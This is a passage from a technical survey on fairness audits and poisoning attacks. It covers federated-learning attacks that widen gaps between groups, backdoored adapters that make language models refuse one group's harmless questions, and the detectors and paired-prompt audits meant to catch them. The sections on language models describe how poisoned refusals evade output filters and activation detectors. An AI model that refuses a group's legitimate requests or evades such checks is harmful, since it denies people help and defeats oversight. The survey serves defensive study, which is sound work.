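The protection is weaker when one group is small, because the share of answers the provider must falsify is roughly the gap it hides times the smaller group's share of the data. If the smaller racial group in COMPAS made up 1% of the data instead of 34%, the provider could hide the same 16.4-point gap by falsifying 0.16% of answers, and 50 check cases would detect this only 6% of the time. Splitting the check cases equally between the two groups would raise the detection rate to about 97%, because the provider must falsify a substantial share of answers in at least one group. Godinot and colleagues similarly suggest sampling the audited cases by group.

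The auditor has to know the model's genuine outputs on the check cases, for example from its public service. Labels from human annotators are a poor substitute. The COMPAS model was right only 67% of the time, so about a third of its genuine outputs would disagree with correct labels.

The method extends to equal opportunity, which would cover missed diagnoses in the X-ray study. The relevant group is then even smaller, since it includes only children with pneumonia rather than all children. A passing result also applies only to people like those in the candidate set.

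### How much can change after an audit

Even an audit with entirely genuine answers covers only the people it checked. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far the demographic parity gap could grow afterwards if the company had to keep its answers for the B people in the audit but could change any others. Let M be the number of decisions that would widen the gap if reversed, meaning rejections in the favoured group and acceptances in the other. Whichever people the auditor checks, the gap can grow by at least

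$$\max\left\{\frac{M-B}{s_{\max}},\,0\right\}$$

where s_max is the size of the larger group. The bound is exact for groups of equal size.

If two groups of 5,000 people have acceptance rates of 60% and 50%, M is 4,500, the sum of the 2,000 people rejected in the first group and the 2,500 accepted in the second. After the best possible audit of 500 people, the gap could still grow by 80 percentage points, from 10 to 90. Ruling out any growth would require checking 4,500 people, nearly half the population.

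The formula can underestimate how much the gap could grow when one group is small. Suppose the favoured group has 9,800 members and the other has 200, with the same acceptance rates. Changing one decision moves the gap by half a point if the person is in the small group and by a hundredth of a point if they are in the large one. For an audit of 50 people, the gap could grow by 41 points according to the formula, but by 65 according to the case-by-case calculation in the proof.

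An auditor can use this imbalance by checking everyone in the small group. A random audit of 500 of these 10,000 people would include about 10 of the group's 200 members, and the gap could still grow by up to about 86 points. Auditing all 200 members and 300 random others would reduce that to 39 points. A small group takes few checks to cover completely, but the auditor has to know which group needs it.

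Verma and colleagues also consider requiring the audit sample itself to show roughly the model's true gap, as a published certificate should. This reduces the auditor's protection somewhat, because some checks go to decisions that the company had no reason to change. In the example with equal groups, a balanced sample of 500 that may misstate the gap by up to 5 points leaves room for the gap to grow by 84 points instead of 80.

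These figures apply to a company that can choose every answer individually. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to logistic regression or a small neural network, the gap grew by much less than the theory allows. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap could grow very little after about 50 checks. A flexible model can treat a few people differently without changing its answers to the rest, so a small audit constrains it less.

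The bounds also assume a single audit. An auditor who keeps collecting answers from ordinary users can compare them with the certified ones, but a legitimate model update would also change some answers.

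## Federated training, where no one sees the data

Hospitals and banks often can't pool their records, because of privacy law or because they compete. Federated learning lets them train a shared model anyway. In each round, a server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, usually in proportion to each client's amount of data, and starts the next round:

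$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,u_k$$

Here u_k is client k's update, n_k is its number of training points and n is the total.

The server never sees a training point, so it can't use EPIc or any other filter that inspects the data. A malicious client also has more freedom than someone who can only add false records, because it can send any numbers as its update. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a single such client can skew a plain average of the updates by any amount.

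### What robust averaging does to a rare group

To limit this, a server can combine the updates with a rule that resists outliers. Yin and colleagues analysed two such rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. A third rule, SparseFed, keeps only a small share of the parameter changes in each round.

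Suppose training must raise one parameter for a model to classify a rare group correctly. Seven clients have no members of the group, and their updates to that parameter are noise: −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. An honest client with many group members sends +3, and a poisoner sends −4.

| Clients | Average | Median | Trimmed mean (one value off each end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary clients and the rare-group client | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
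| The same eight and the poisoner | −0.11 | 0 | 0 |

The median stops the poisoner from pushing the parameter the wrong way, but it also discards the honest client's update. Even without an attacker, it removes most of the change the group needs.

The theory behind these rules doesn't cover such a client. Yin and colleagues assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. With m clients, n points per client and a share α of the clients malicious, they prove that the error of the trimmed mean is of order

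$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate for strongly convex losses. The first term shrinks with n because honest clients then differ only by sampling noise. A client with a rare group differs from the others however much data it has.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured how much these rules reduced accuracy compared with plain averaging. They used 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The trimmed mean dropped the two highest and two lowest of the ten values, and SparseFed kept less than 5% of the parameters. The table lists the accuracy losses in percentage points, with standard deviations over three runs.

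| Rule | How the data were split | Fall in worst-group accuracy | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Randomly | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | Randomly | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed | Randomly | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
| SparseFed with momentum | Randomly | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed with momentum | Rare groups on 10% of clients | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

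The result is clearest with the median, where the worst group's accuracy fell 24 points with no real change in overall accuracy. The SparseFed results vary too much between runs to show whether concentrating the rare groups on a few clients made things worse.

The rare groups suffered even under a random split, which doesn't spread a very small group evenly across clients. If a server divided the Waterbirds training images among 100 clients at random, about 57 of the clients would have no waterbirds on land, and a median would mostly reflect those clients' updates. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues report no attack success rates for these runs, so the results show how much the rules harmed the rare groups but not how much protection they gave.

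### Attacks on the gap between groups

*Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) introduced the idea of a client that tries to make the shared model unfair. Later attacks do this with less effect on overall accuracy.

*EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) describes an attack meant to lower accuracy for one demographic group and keep it high for the other. The malicious client first trains honestly. It then finds the neurons that contribute least to predictions for the favoured group and changes mainly those, using local examples that make the model worse for the targeted group. A penalty keeps the result close to the honest update. The attacker doesn't know how the server combines updates or which fairness method it uses.

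On CelebA with plain averaging, the attack raised the equal-opportunity gap between men and women from 0.23 to 0.41, while overall accuracy fell from 91% to 88%. Each participant had a 10% chance of being malicious according to the results table, though a later passage implies 30%. With SparseFed, the gap was still above 0.35. Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, sometimes rejected the poisoned update, but the gap mostly stayed above 0.3.

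Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, build the goal into the malicious client's loss function:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell(\theta) - \lambda M(\theta)$$

The attacker subtracts λM from the loss, where M is the demographic parity gap or the equalized-odds gap. The malicious client's model therefore stays reasonably accurate while its gap widens. A developer who wanted a fair model would add λM instead.

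The table shows the demographic parity gap on Adult with ten clients, averaged over ten runs. In the split by attribute, clients have different kinds of people in their data. FairFed and FairTrade are methods for keeping federated models fair. FairTrade has each client train under a fairness constraint and searches for a balance between fairness and accuracy.

| Rule | Random split, no attack | Random split, one attacker | Split by attribute, no attack | Split by attribute, one attacker | Split by attribute, two attackers |
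|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.314 | 0.591 | 0.986 |
| Median | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.415 | 0.946 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.339 | 0.420 | 0.976 |
| FairFed | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.324 | 0.605 | 0.983 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.085 |

With the random split, one attacker changed accuracy by less than 2 points under every rule in the table. One attacker lowered accuracy by 5 to 13 points when the data was split by attribute. The median and trimmed mean limited the damage from a single attacker but failed against two when the clients' data differed. Accuracy then fell to between 49% and 58%, so that attack would have been easy to notice.

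The paper's headline figure, a 90% increase in bias, comes from FairTrade on another data set, KDD. The gap there rose from 0.001 to 0.010, and Kasyap and colleagues got 90% by dividing the increase by the final value. The gap grew tenfold but reached only one percentage point, so the 28-point rises in the table are much more worrying.

Neither attack was tailored to a particular rule, so these failures didn't require an adaptive poisoner. A gap can widen because one group does worse or the other does better, so the figures don't measure target damage as Jagielski and colleagues define it.

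In a recommender system, an attacker may want to push chosen items to one subgroup, such as supplements to older people, without showing them to everyone else. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack in systems where each user's device is a client. Malicious clients simulate users who like products associated with the subgroup and users who don't. They then send updates that make the model recommend the chosen items only to the first kind of user.

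With 0.1% to 0.2% of users malicious, the chosen items reached the top five recommendations of every targeted user on three data sets, and of 4% to 6% of other users. The targeting was much less precise in the top ten, where the items reached 12% to 58% of other users. The percentages for the smallest data set imply that it had at most eight targeted users. The median weakened the attack when very few users were malicious, but it became ineffective once 1% were, and it noticeably worsened the recommendations.

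### Weighting clients by fairness

The median ignores how a client's model treats different groups. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, use that information to set the clients' weights. Each client measures the current model's equal-opportunity gap F_k on its own data, and the server works out the gap F over everyone's data. The weights then change according to how far each client's gap is from the overall one:

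$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \beta\Big(d_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} d_i\Big), \qquad d_k = |F - F_k|$$

K is the number of clients, and β sets how quickly the weights change. Ezzeldin and colleagues designed the rule for honest clients with different kinds of data. It favors clients whose gap is close to the overall gap, even when that gap is large. If the overall gap is 0.30, a client with a gap of 0.30 gains weight and a client with no gap loses it.

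In the random split on Adult, FairFed did no better against the attack than plain averaging. Kasyap and colleagues attribute this to the clients having such similar data that they all get nearly the same score. On CelebA, Meerza and Liu's attack raised FairFed's gap from 0.16 to 0.31, which is higher than the 0.23 of an unattacked model with no fairness method.

*Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack adapted to FairFed. The malicious client trains its model to have the same gap as the overall model, so its d_k is zero and its weight grows. In a calculation with three clients of equal size, the attacker held all the weight after four rounds. In practice the attack was weak. On German credit data, the attacker's weight rose only from 0.342 to 0.349, and its own gap was 0.145, compared with 0.696 when it tried to be as unfair as possible. The overall gap includes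 the attacker's own, so the attacker can keep matching it only if its gap equals the average gap of the honest clients, which was zero in that test. On two other data sets, the attacker never matched the overall gap.

Their own rule, Fairis, uses the absolute size of each client's gap:

$$w_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}, \qquad \eta > 1$$

With η = 1.01 and gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18, the weights are 0.09, 0.44 and 0.47. A larger gap means a smaller weight, but no client's weight can reach zero. The server also shrinks any update longer than a limit C down to length C, since a client could otherwise make up for a small weight by sending a huge update. Client k can therefore move the shared model by at most w_k C in each round.

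Trivedi and colleagues tested Fairis with three clients, one of them malicious, that shared only some layers of their networks. The table shows the attacker's weight, which would be 0.333 if all clients counted equally. The figures in brackets show the difference, in points, between the attacker's accuracy and the same client's accuracy without an attack. A smaller difference means a stealthier attack.

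| Data | Weak attack | Medium attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.224 (6.3) | 0.118 (7.0) | 0.005 (14.5) |
| Taiwan credit | 0.198 (0.5) | 0.152 (3.8) | 0.048 (11.1) |
| Adult | 0.335 (18.3) | 0.336 (23.8) | 0.183 (20.1) |

On the Taiwan data, Fairis cut the weight of an attacker that accuracy checks would have missed. On Adult, it gave the attacker slightly more than an equal share of the weight in the weak and medium attacks, because the honest clients' models were on average less fair than the attacker's.

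Giving the attacker a smaller weight also didn't always help the honest clients. Under the strong attack, their average gap was lower with Fairis than with equal weights on the Taiwan data (0.41 versus 0.54), but higher on Adult (0.51 versus 0.48). These figures are averages over only three runs. Trivedi and colleagues did not test FairTrade, which they call the strongest published baseline against this kind of attack.

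Fairis can also penalize an honest client that serves a rare group. If that client's model still has a gap of 0.60 after local training and the others have gaps of 0.10, the client gets less than half the weight of each of the others.

### False fairness scores

Trivedi and colleagues assume that every client reports its true gap, and they did not test an attacker who lies about it. If the client with a gap of 0.85 in the example above reported zero, its weight under the formula would rise from 0.09 to 0.38, more than either honest client's. Fairis would then be a worse defense than equal weights, because it would give the attacker more influence.

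Verifying who sent a score doesn't help, because the sender is a legitimate participant. Trivedi and colleagues suggest a cryptographic proof that the client calculated the score correctly. But a malicious client could correctly calculate the score on local data it chose to make its model look fair. The score also covers only the attribute the clients measure, so, like an audit by attribute, it can miss an attack on a cluster.

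FairFed makes it even easier for a client to lie. Clients calculate their own weights and send weighted updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum to the server. A client could inflate its weight, and the server would have no individual figure to check. Secure aggregation also rules out taking an ordinary median, which requires each client's values.

### Auditing without group labels

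A server that holds no records and no group labels can't run a slice audit itself. It can ask the clients for their local gaps, but these may be very different from the gap across the whole population. Suppose one client has 99 qualified men and one qualified woman, and the model accepts all of them. Another has one qualified man and 99 qualified women, and the model rejects all of them. Each client reports a gap of zero, yet the model accepts 99% of qualified men and 1% of qualified women. A client with no members of one group can't calculate a gap at all, so FairFed uses accuracy instead for such clients.

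Adding up counts across clients works better. For each slice, every client reports how many test cases it has and how many the model gets right, and secure aggregation gives the server the totals. This requires clients to record the same attributes, and some won't have them. *Federating for Learning Group Fair Models* (2021) offers a way to train for the worst-off group when each client has data on only some groups, but it also depends on knowing who belongs to which group. Finding slices by clustering is harder because the clients would have to share representations of their data or agree on the clusters in some other way.

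A malicious client can also falsify the counts. Suppose the honest clients have 50 test cases from the attacked subgroup and the model gets 20 right, or 40%. If the attacker reports 200 invented cases, all correct, the total becomes 220 out of 250, or 88%. The server receives only the totals, so it can't detect that one client supplied four-fifths of the cases. Attacks on small subgroups are the easiest to hide this way because they require the fewest invented cases.

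## Language models poisoned against particular groups

A classifier fails a group by misclassifying its members. A language model writes free text, so it can also refuse to answer them, give them worse advice or rank them below equally good candidates. A prompt may name the group or only hint at it through a first name, a university or a dialect. Prompts also lack the fixed columns that limit the possible slices in census records. Twenty groups, fifty topics and five ways of signalling the group already make 5,000 slices.

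Worse advice is hard to measure because an answer can be defensible but still less useful than another. Refusals are easier to count, and the most direct evidence on this kind of attack is about refusals.

### Refusing one group's questions

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* describes an attack on alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. The attacker adds examples that teach the model to decline harmless requests connected with a chosen group. The attack needs no trigger phrase, and the poisoned examples survived a loss filter. In the main scenario, the attacker trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that customizes an existing model, and publishes it for others to use. A developer who downloads the adapter may never see the poisoned data.

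Two tests measured the harm in applications. For the first, the researchers built a medical chatbot on Llama-7B. After the poisoned training stage, they trained it on 10,000 genuine doctor-patient exchanges, which should have weakened the poisoning. They then asked it 100 medical questions as South Asian patients and the same 100 as patients of other ethnicities. With 1% of the first-stage data poisoned, the chatbot refused 23% of the South Asian patients' questions and very few of the others, a demographic parity gap of 23 percentage points.

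The second test used Llama2-13B to summarize résumés and then judge whether the candidates suited the job. It compared 100 résumés of suitable Stanford graduates with copies that named other universities. The poisoned model refused to summarize some of the Stanford résumés, and the missing summary counted against the candidate. At 1% poison, the system rejected 27% of the Stanford résumés and 2% of the copies. The paper gives the gap as about 27%, but these rates differ by 25 points. With 100 prompts per group, the 23% and 27% figures have margins of error of 8 or 9 points.

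Refusals rose with the share of poisoned data. Averaged over four targets (men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers), Llama2-7B refused 68% of requests about the target when 2% of the data was poisoned and about 90% at 12%, but it refused only around 2% of unrelated requests. Targeting a single context, such as the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, took less poison, with 0.2% of the data producing a refusal rate of 73%. The poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on general helpfulness and safety, so the usual benchmarks would not reveal the attack.

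None of the defences in the paper stopped the attack. A detector that inspects adapter weights missed all ten adapters poisoned this way, although it flagged adapters poisoned in other ways. Another detector, which looks for unusual internal activations, caught nearly all prompts that set off conventional backdoors, but only about 5 to 13% of those that set off a targeted refusal. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but its F1 scores suggest they are the share of affected prompts caught. The researchers had trained this detector on refusals about men and tested it on refusals about the Democratic Party, so it may have learned to recognize one target instead of poisoned refusals in general.

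Further training on 1,000 clean examples about cricket weakened the attack, but after 150 passes the model still refused 19 to 27% of targeted requests. Robust aggregation also failed against a federated version of the attack. The researchers did not adapt the attack to any of these defences.

### Why a refusal looks normal

Output filters look for harmful content, which a refusal doesn't contain, so they miss a model poisoned to refuse one group's questions more often. A single refused medical question also looks like an ordinary mistake, because developers train models to decline risky requests and expect them to be overcautious at times. Finding the pattern requires comparing refusals across groups.

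Teaching a model to refuse may also change it less than teaching it something new. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the original model refuses a prompt with probability p and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability α, the smallest possible change is

$$D(\alpha\,\|\,p) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

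Raising the refusal rate from 1% to 90% is a change of 3.8 on this scale. Raising the rate of a particular answer from one in a million to 90% is a change of 12.1, and more if the model must also learn new wording. In an experiment with 100 prompts, teaching refusals changed the adapter's parameters less than teaching new answers did.

The paper concludes that making a model refuse takes a smaller change than making it give a new answer if refusal was initially at least as likely, or if the new answer requires any extra change for new wording. The first condition is enough, but the second isn't, because a slightly vaguer answer might have had a 30% chance from the start, and pushing the model towards it could take a smaller change than causing a refusal, even with some new wording. An attack that made answers slightly worse for one group could therefore leave an even smaller trace than one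 that caused refusals, and auditors would find the damage harder to count.

### How much poison a larger model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, while 100 documents were too few. In fine-tuning, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

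These experiments covered three triggered behaviours: producing gibberish, switching from English to German, and complying with harmful requests. None singled out a group of people. Clean data about a group can dilute poison aimed at it, so the number of poisoned examples needed might grow with the number of clean ones about the group. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* varied the share of poison in a training set of fixed size, so it doesn't show whether this happens. Gupta and colleagues found more damage in larger language models, but they held the ratio of poison to subgroup size constant.

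Even for backdoors with triggers, the number of poisoned documents needed may depend on the behaviour being planted. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were easier to poison. However, a backdoor that made a model run a malicious command on 20% of test prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1% did so on only 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents.

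A few poisoned examples can affect a whole category. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested poison that makes a model insert chosen items into its answers. Ten poisoned examples mentioned seven different years, but the models produced 39 on average, and 82% of the items they produced had never appeared in the poison. Other tasks were almost unaffected. This result concerns years rather than people, but an attack on a group similarly has to reach members the attacker never listed.

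Speakers of less common languages may be especially vulnerable to poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that outsiders can get practical amounts of poisoned text into web-scale training data, and suggests that they could more easily saturate the data for languages with little text online.

Adding clean data from other users' requests can make poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, all requested by a user called Michael and written by another copy of the model that had been told to reply in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. Then Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists that the original model had written normally for other users. The resulting model replied in German to 72% of prompts that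 mentioned Michael, and to none of the prompts with other names or no name.

Their explanation is that in the poisoned data, the name always occurs together with the task of continuing a list. The model tends to link the hidden trait to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the name shift the link to the name. A simple regression model gives the strength of the effect as

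$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c are constants. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With only 100 poisoned examples, it can't exceed 6% however much clean data there is. In the experiment, the attack needed about 500.

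A first name can signal a person's sex or ethnicity, and ordinary fine-tuning data contains plenty of normal answers to everyone else. But most of these experiments used a single name, so they don't show how strong the effect would be for a group that prompts can signal in many ways.

### Screening the fine-tuning data

Screening the examples one at a time would have passed every list of numbers in that experiment. Training a test model on only the suspicious examples would have found nothing either. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared, so a developer could try removing whatever identifies a group. That is difficult when the cue is a dialect, and undesirable in medicine, where the right advice can depend on a patient's sex or ethnicity.

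Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, looked for a pattern across the whole data set instead. They instructed a model to hold a stereotype, had it write stories and computer programs, and removed every text that mentioned the stereotyped group. Training on the remaining texts still passed on the stereotype. They measured bias with questions whose right answer is "unknown" because they don't contain enough information to blame anyone. After training on stories with a stereotype about Muslims, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score rose by 31.7 points for Muslims and fell by an average of 3.0 points for other religions.

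Cho and colleagues report that general ability hardly changed and that the largest drop on any benchmark was 0.12 percentage points. Changes this small would be surprising after any fine-tuning. If the figures are fractions rather than percentage points, one model lost 12 points, which a developer would notice.

Their screen asks whether the data look as if a biased model had written them. For each response r to a prompt x, it computes how much more likely the response becomes when a stereotype s is added to the prompt:

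$$w = \log p(r \mid x, s) - \log p(r \mid x)$$

The screen then compares the average of w with the averages for 20 harmless sentences of the same form, and flags the data set if the stereotype's average is more than three standard deviations above theirs. It flagged 15 of 24 biased data sets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six data sets with the stereotype about Muslims, but only one of six with a stereotype about men as leaders. Twelve neutral tests are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a screen with a true rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms in 12 tests about 7% of the time.

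The defender must also guess the stereotype. Cho and colleagues estimate that a clean data set has up to a 0.5% chance of failing each test, so trying 1,000 stereotypes could produce about five false alarms. Each model screened only data it had generated itself, because using a model from another family caused false alarms. In principle, s could be an instruction to refuse one group's questions, but the tests covered only stereotypes. Cho and colleagues did not test the screen against an attacker who tries to evade it.

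*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) reports adaptive tests on models that summarize documents. The method estimates how strongly each training example influences the model's behaviour on 1,000 clean documents and selects the most influential 20%. It checks these for signs of manipulation, such as more negative descriptions of one demographic group than of another. It then trains the model to fit the flagged examples worse, which reverses much of their effect.

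Thota and Nilizadeh report that when 10% of the data was poisoned to skew how summaries portray demographic groups, the method found 84 to 88% of the poison, depending on the model. But the method checks only the top 20%, which contained 71 to 78% of the poison. The reported figures probably count only the poison in that 20%, in which case the method found 60 to 69% of the total.

In the adaptive test, the attacker spread the poison evenly across examples with high, medium and low influence. Reported recall over all types of poison fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, and the true figure may again be lower. The check for group bias counts negative descriptions, so it would miss refusals because they don't describe anyone.

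### Asking the same question for different groups

A paired-prompt audit tests the finished model by sending it pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention and comparing the answers across many questions. Unlike a slice audit, it can reveal unequal refusals without correct labels. It also works for small groups, because the auditor can write as many prompts as necessary.

Only pairs with different outcomes carry information. If the model treats two groups alike, the refusal in such a pair is equally likely to fall on either group. The chance that all k of these refusals fall on one particular group is

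$$2^{-k}$$

An auditor who checks 1,000 groups and accepts a 5% risk of any false alarm therefore needs k = 15. If a model refuses the targeted group 23% of the time, like the medical chatbot, and never refuses the comparison group, the auditor needs about 80 pairs for an 80% chance of finding 15 refusals.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* used prompts of this kind to measure its attack, so paired prompts can detect a poisoned refusal when the auditor tries the right group and topic. There seems to be no published test in which the auditor didn't know the target. A narrow attack would be much harder to find. If a model refused 75% of a group's questions on one topic out of fifty, an audit spread evenly over the topics would find a refusal in only 1.5% of pairs.

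The auditor also has to vary the right cue. Clarke and colleagues' model reacted to one first name and none of the other names tested, so pairs that state ethnicity outright would miss a bias tied to names. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares explicit user profiles with cues from dialect. Refusal counts can also be wrong, because a program that searches for typical refusal phrases can miss "soft refusals", in which the model steers the conversation away without openly declining. That study had people check the program's decisions on a sample balanced across models, topics and predicted refusals.

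Unequal refusals don't prove that a model was attacked. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary models refuse harmful requests, such as jokes mocking a group, at different rates for different groups, and that the pattern differs between single and combined groups. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that when prompts ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, needless refusals vary with the model and the wording. An audit should therefore use several wordings of each question.

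A developer who installs an adapter can use the original model as a baseline by running the same prompt pairs with and without the adapter. A refusal gap that appears only with the adapter must come from the adapter, though not necessarily from poisoning. To judge differences in advice, the auditor needs someone who knows the subject, because the best answer may properly differ between groups.

### Preference training for the worst-off group

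Many developers also train models on people's preferences between two answers. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), lowers the following loss for each prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

$$\ell = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

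Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this stage, β sets how strongly the preferences count, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Like group DRO, group-robust preference training computes the average loss for each group and minimizes the highest. It is meant to keep the majority's preferences from overriding everyone else's.

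An attacker can flip preference labels so that a refusal is preferred to a helpful answer when the prompt concerns one group. Suppose the group accounts for 1,000 of 100,000 preference pairs and the attacker flips 600 of them. The flipped pairs make up 0.6% of the data but 60% of the group's pairs. As with group DRO, the group's high loss increases its weight in training, which pushes the model towards refusing.

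Preference data is harder to defend because people honestly disagree about which answer is better. If the model can't tell the pairs apart, a group that splits 60 to 40 has the same lowest possible loss as a unanimous group with 40% of its labels flipped. The choice of groups also matters. If the developer groups pairs by who gave the preference, an attack on prompts about South Asian patients may be spread across all the groups, and the group weights will barely change.

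*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier robust methods for fixed preference data sets dealt with random noise or shifts in the data. It proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of deliberately flipped preference labels, and cites work by Yang and colleagues in which an attacker steers a model by flipping a small, chosen set of preferences. The limit covers the whole data set, so a limit of 1% would let an attacker flip every pair in a group that supplies 1% of the data. There seems to be no published test of group-robust preference training against poison aimed at one group.
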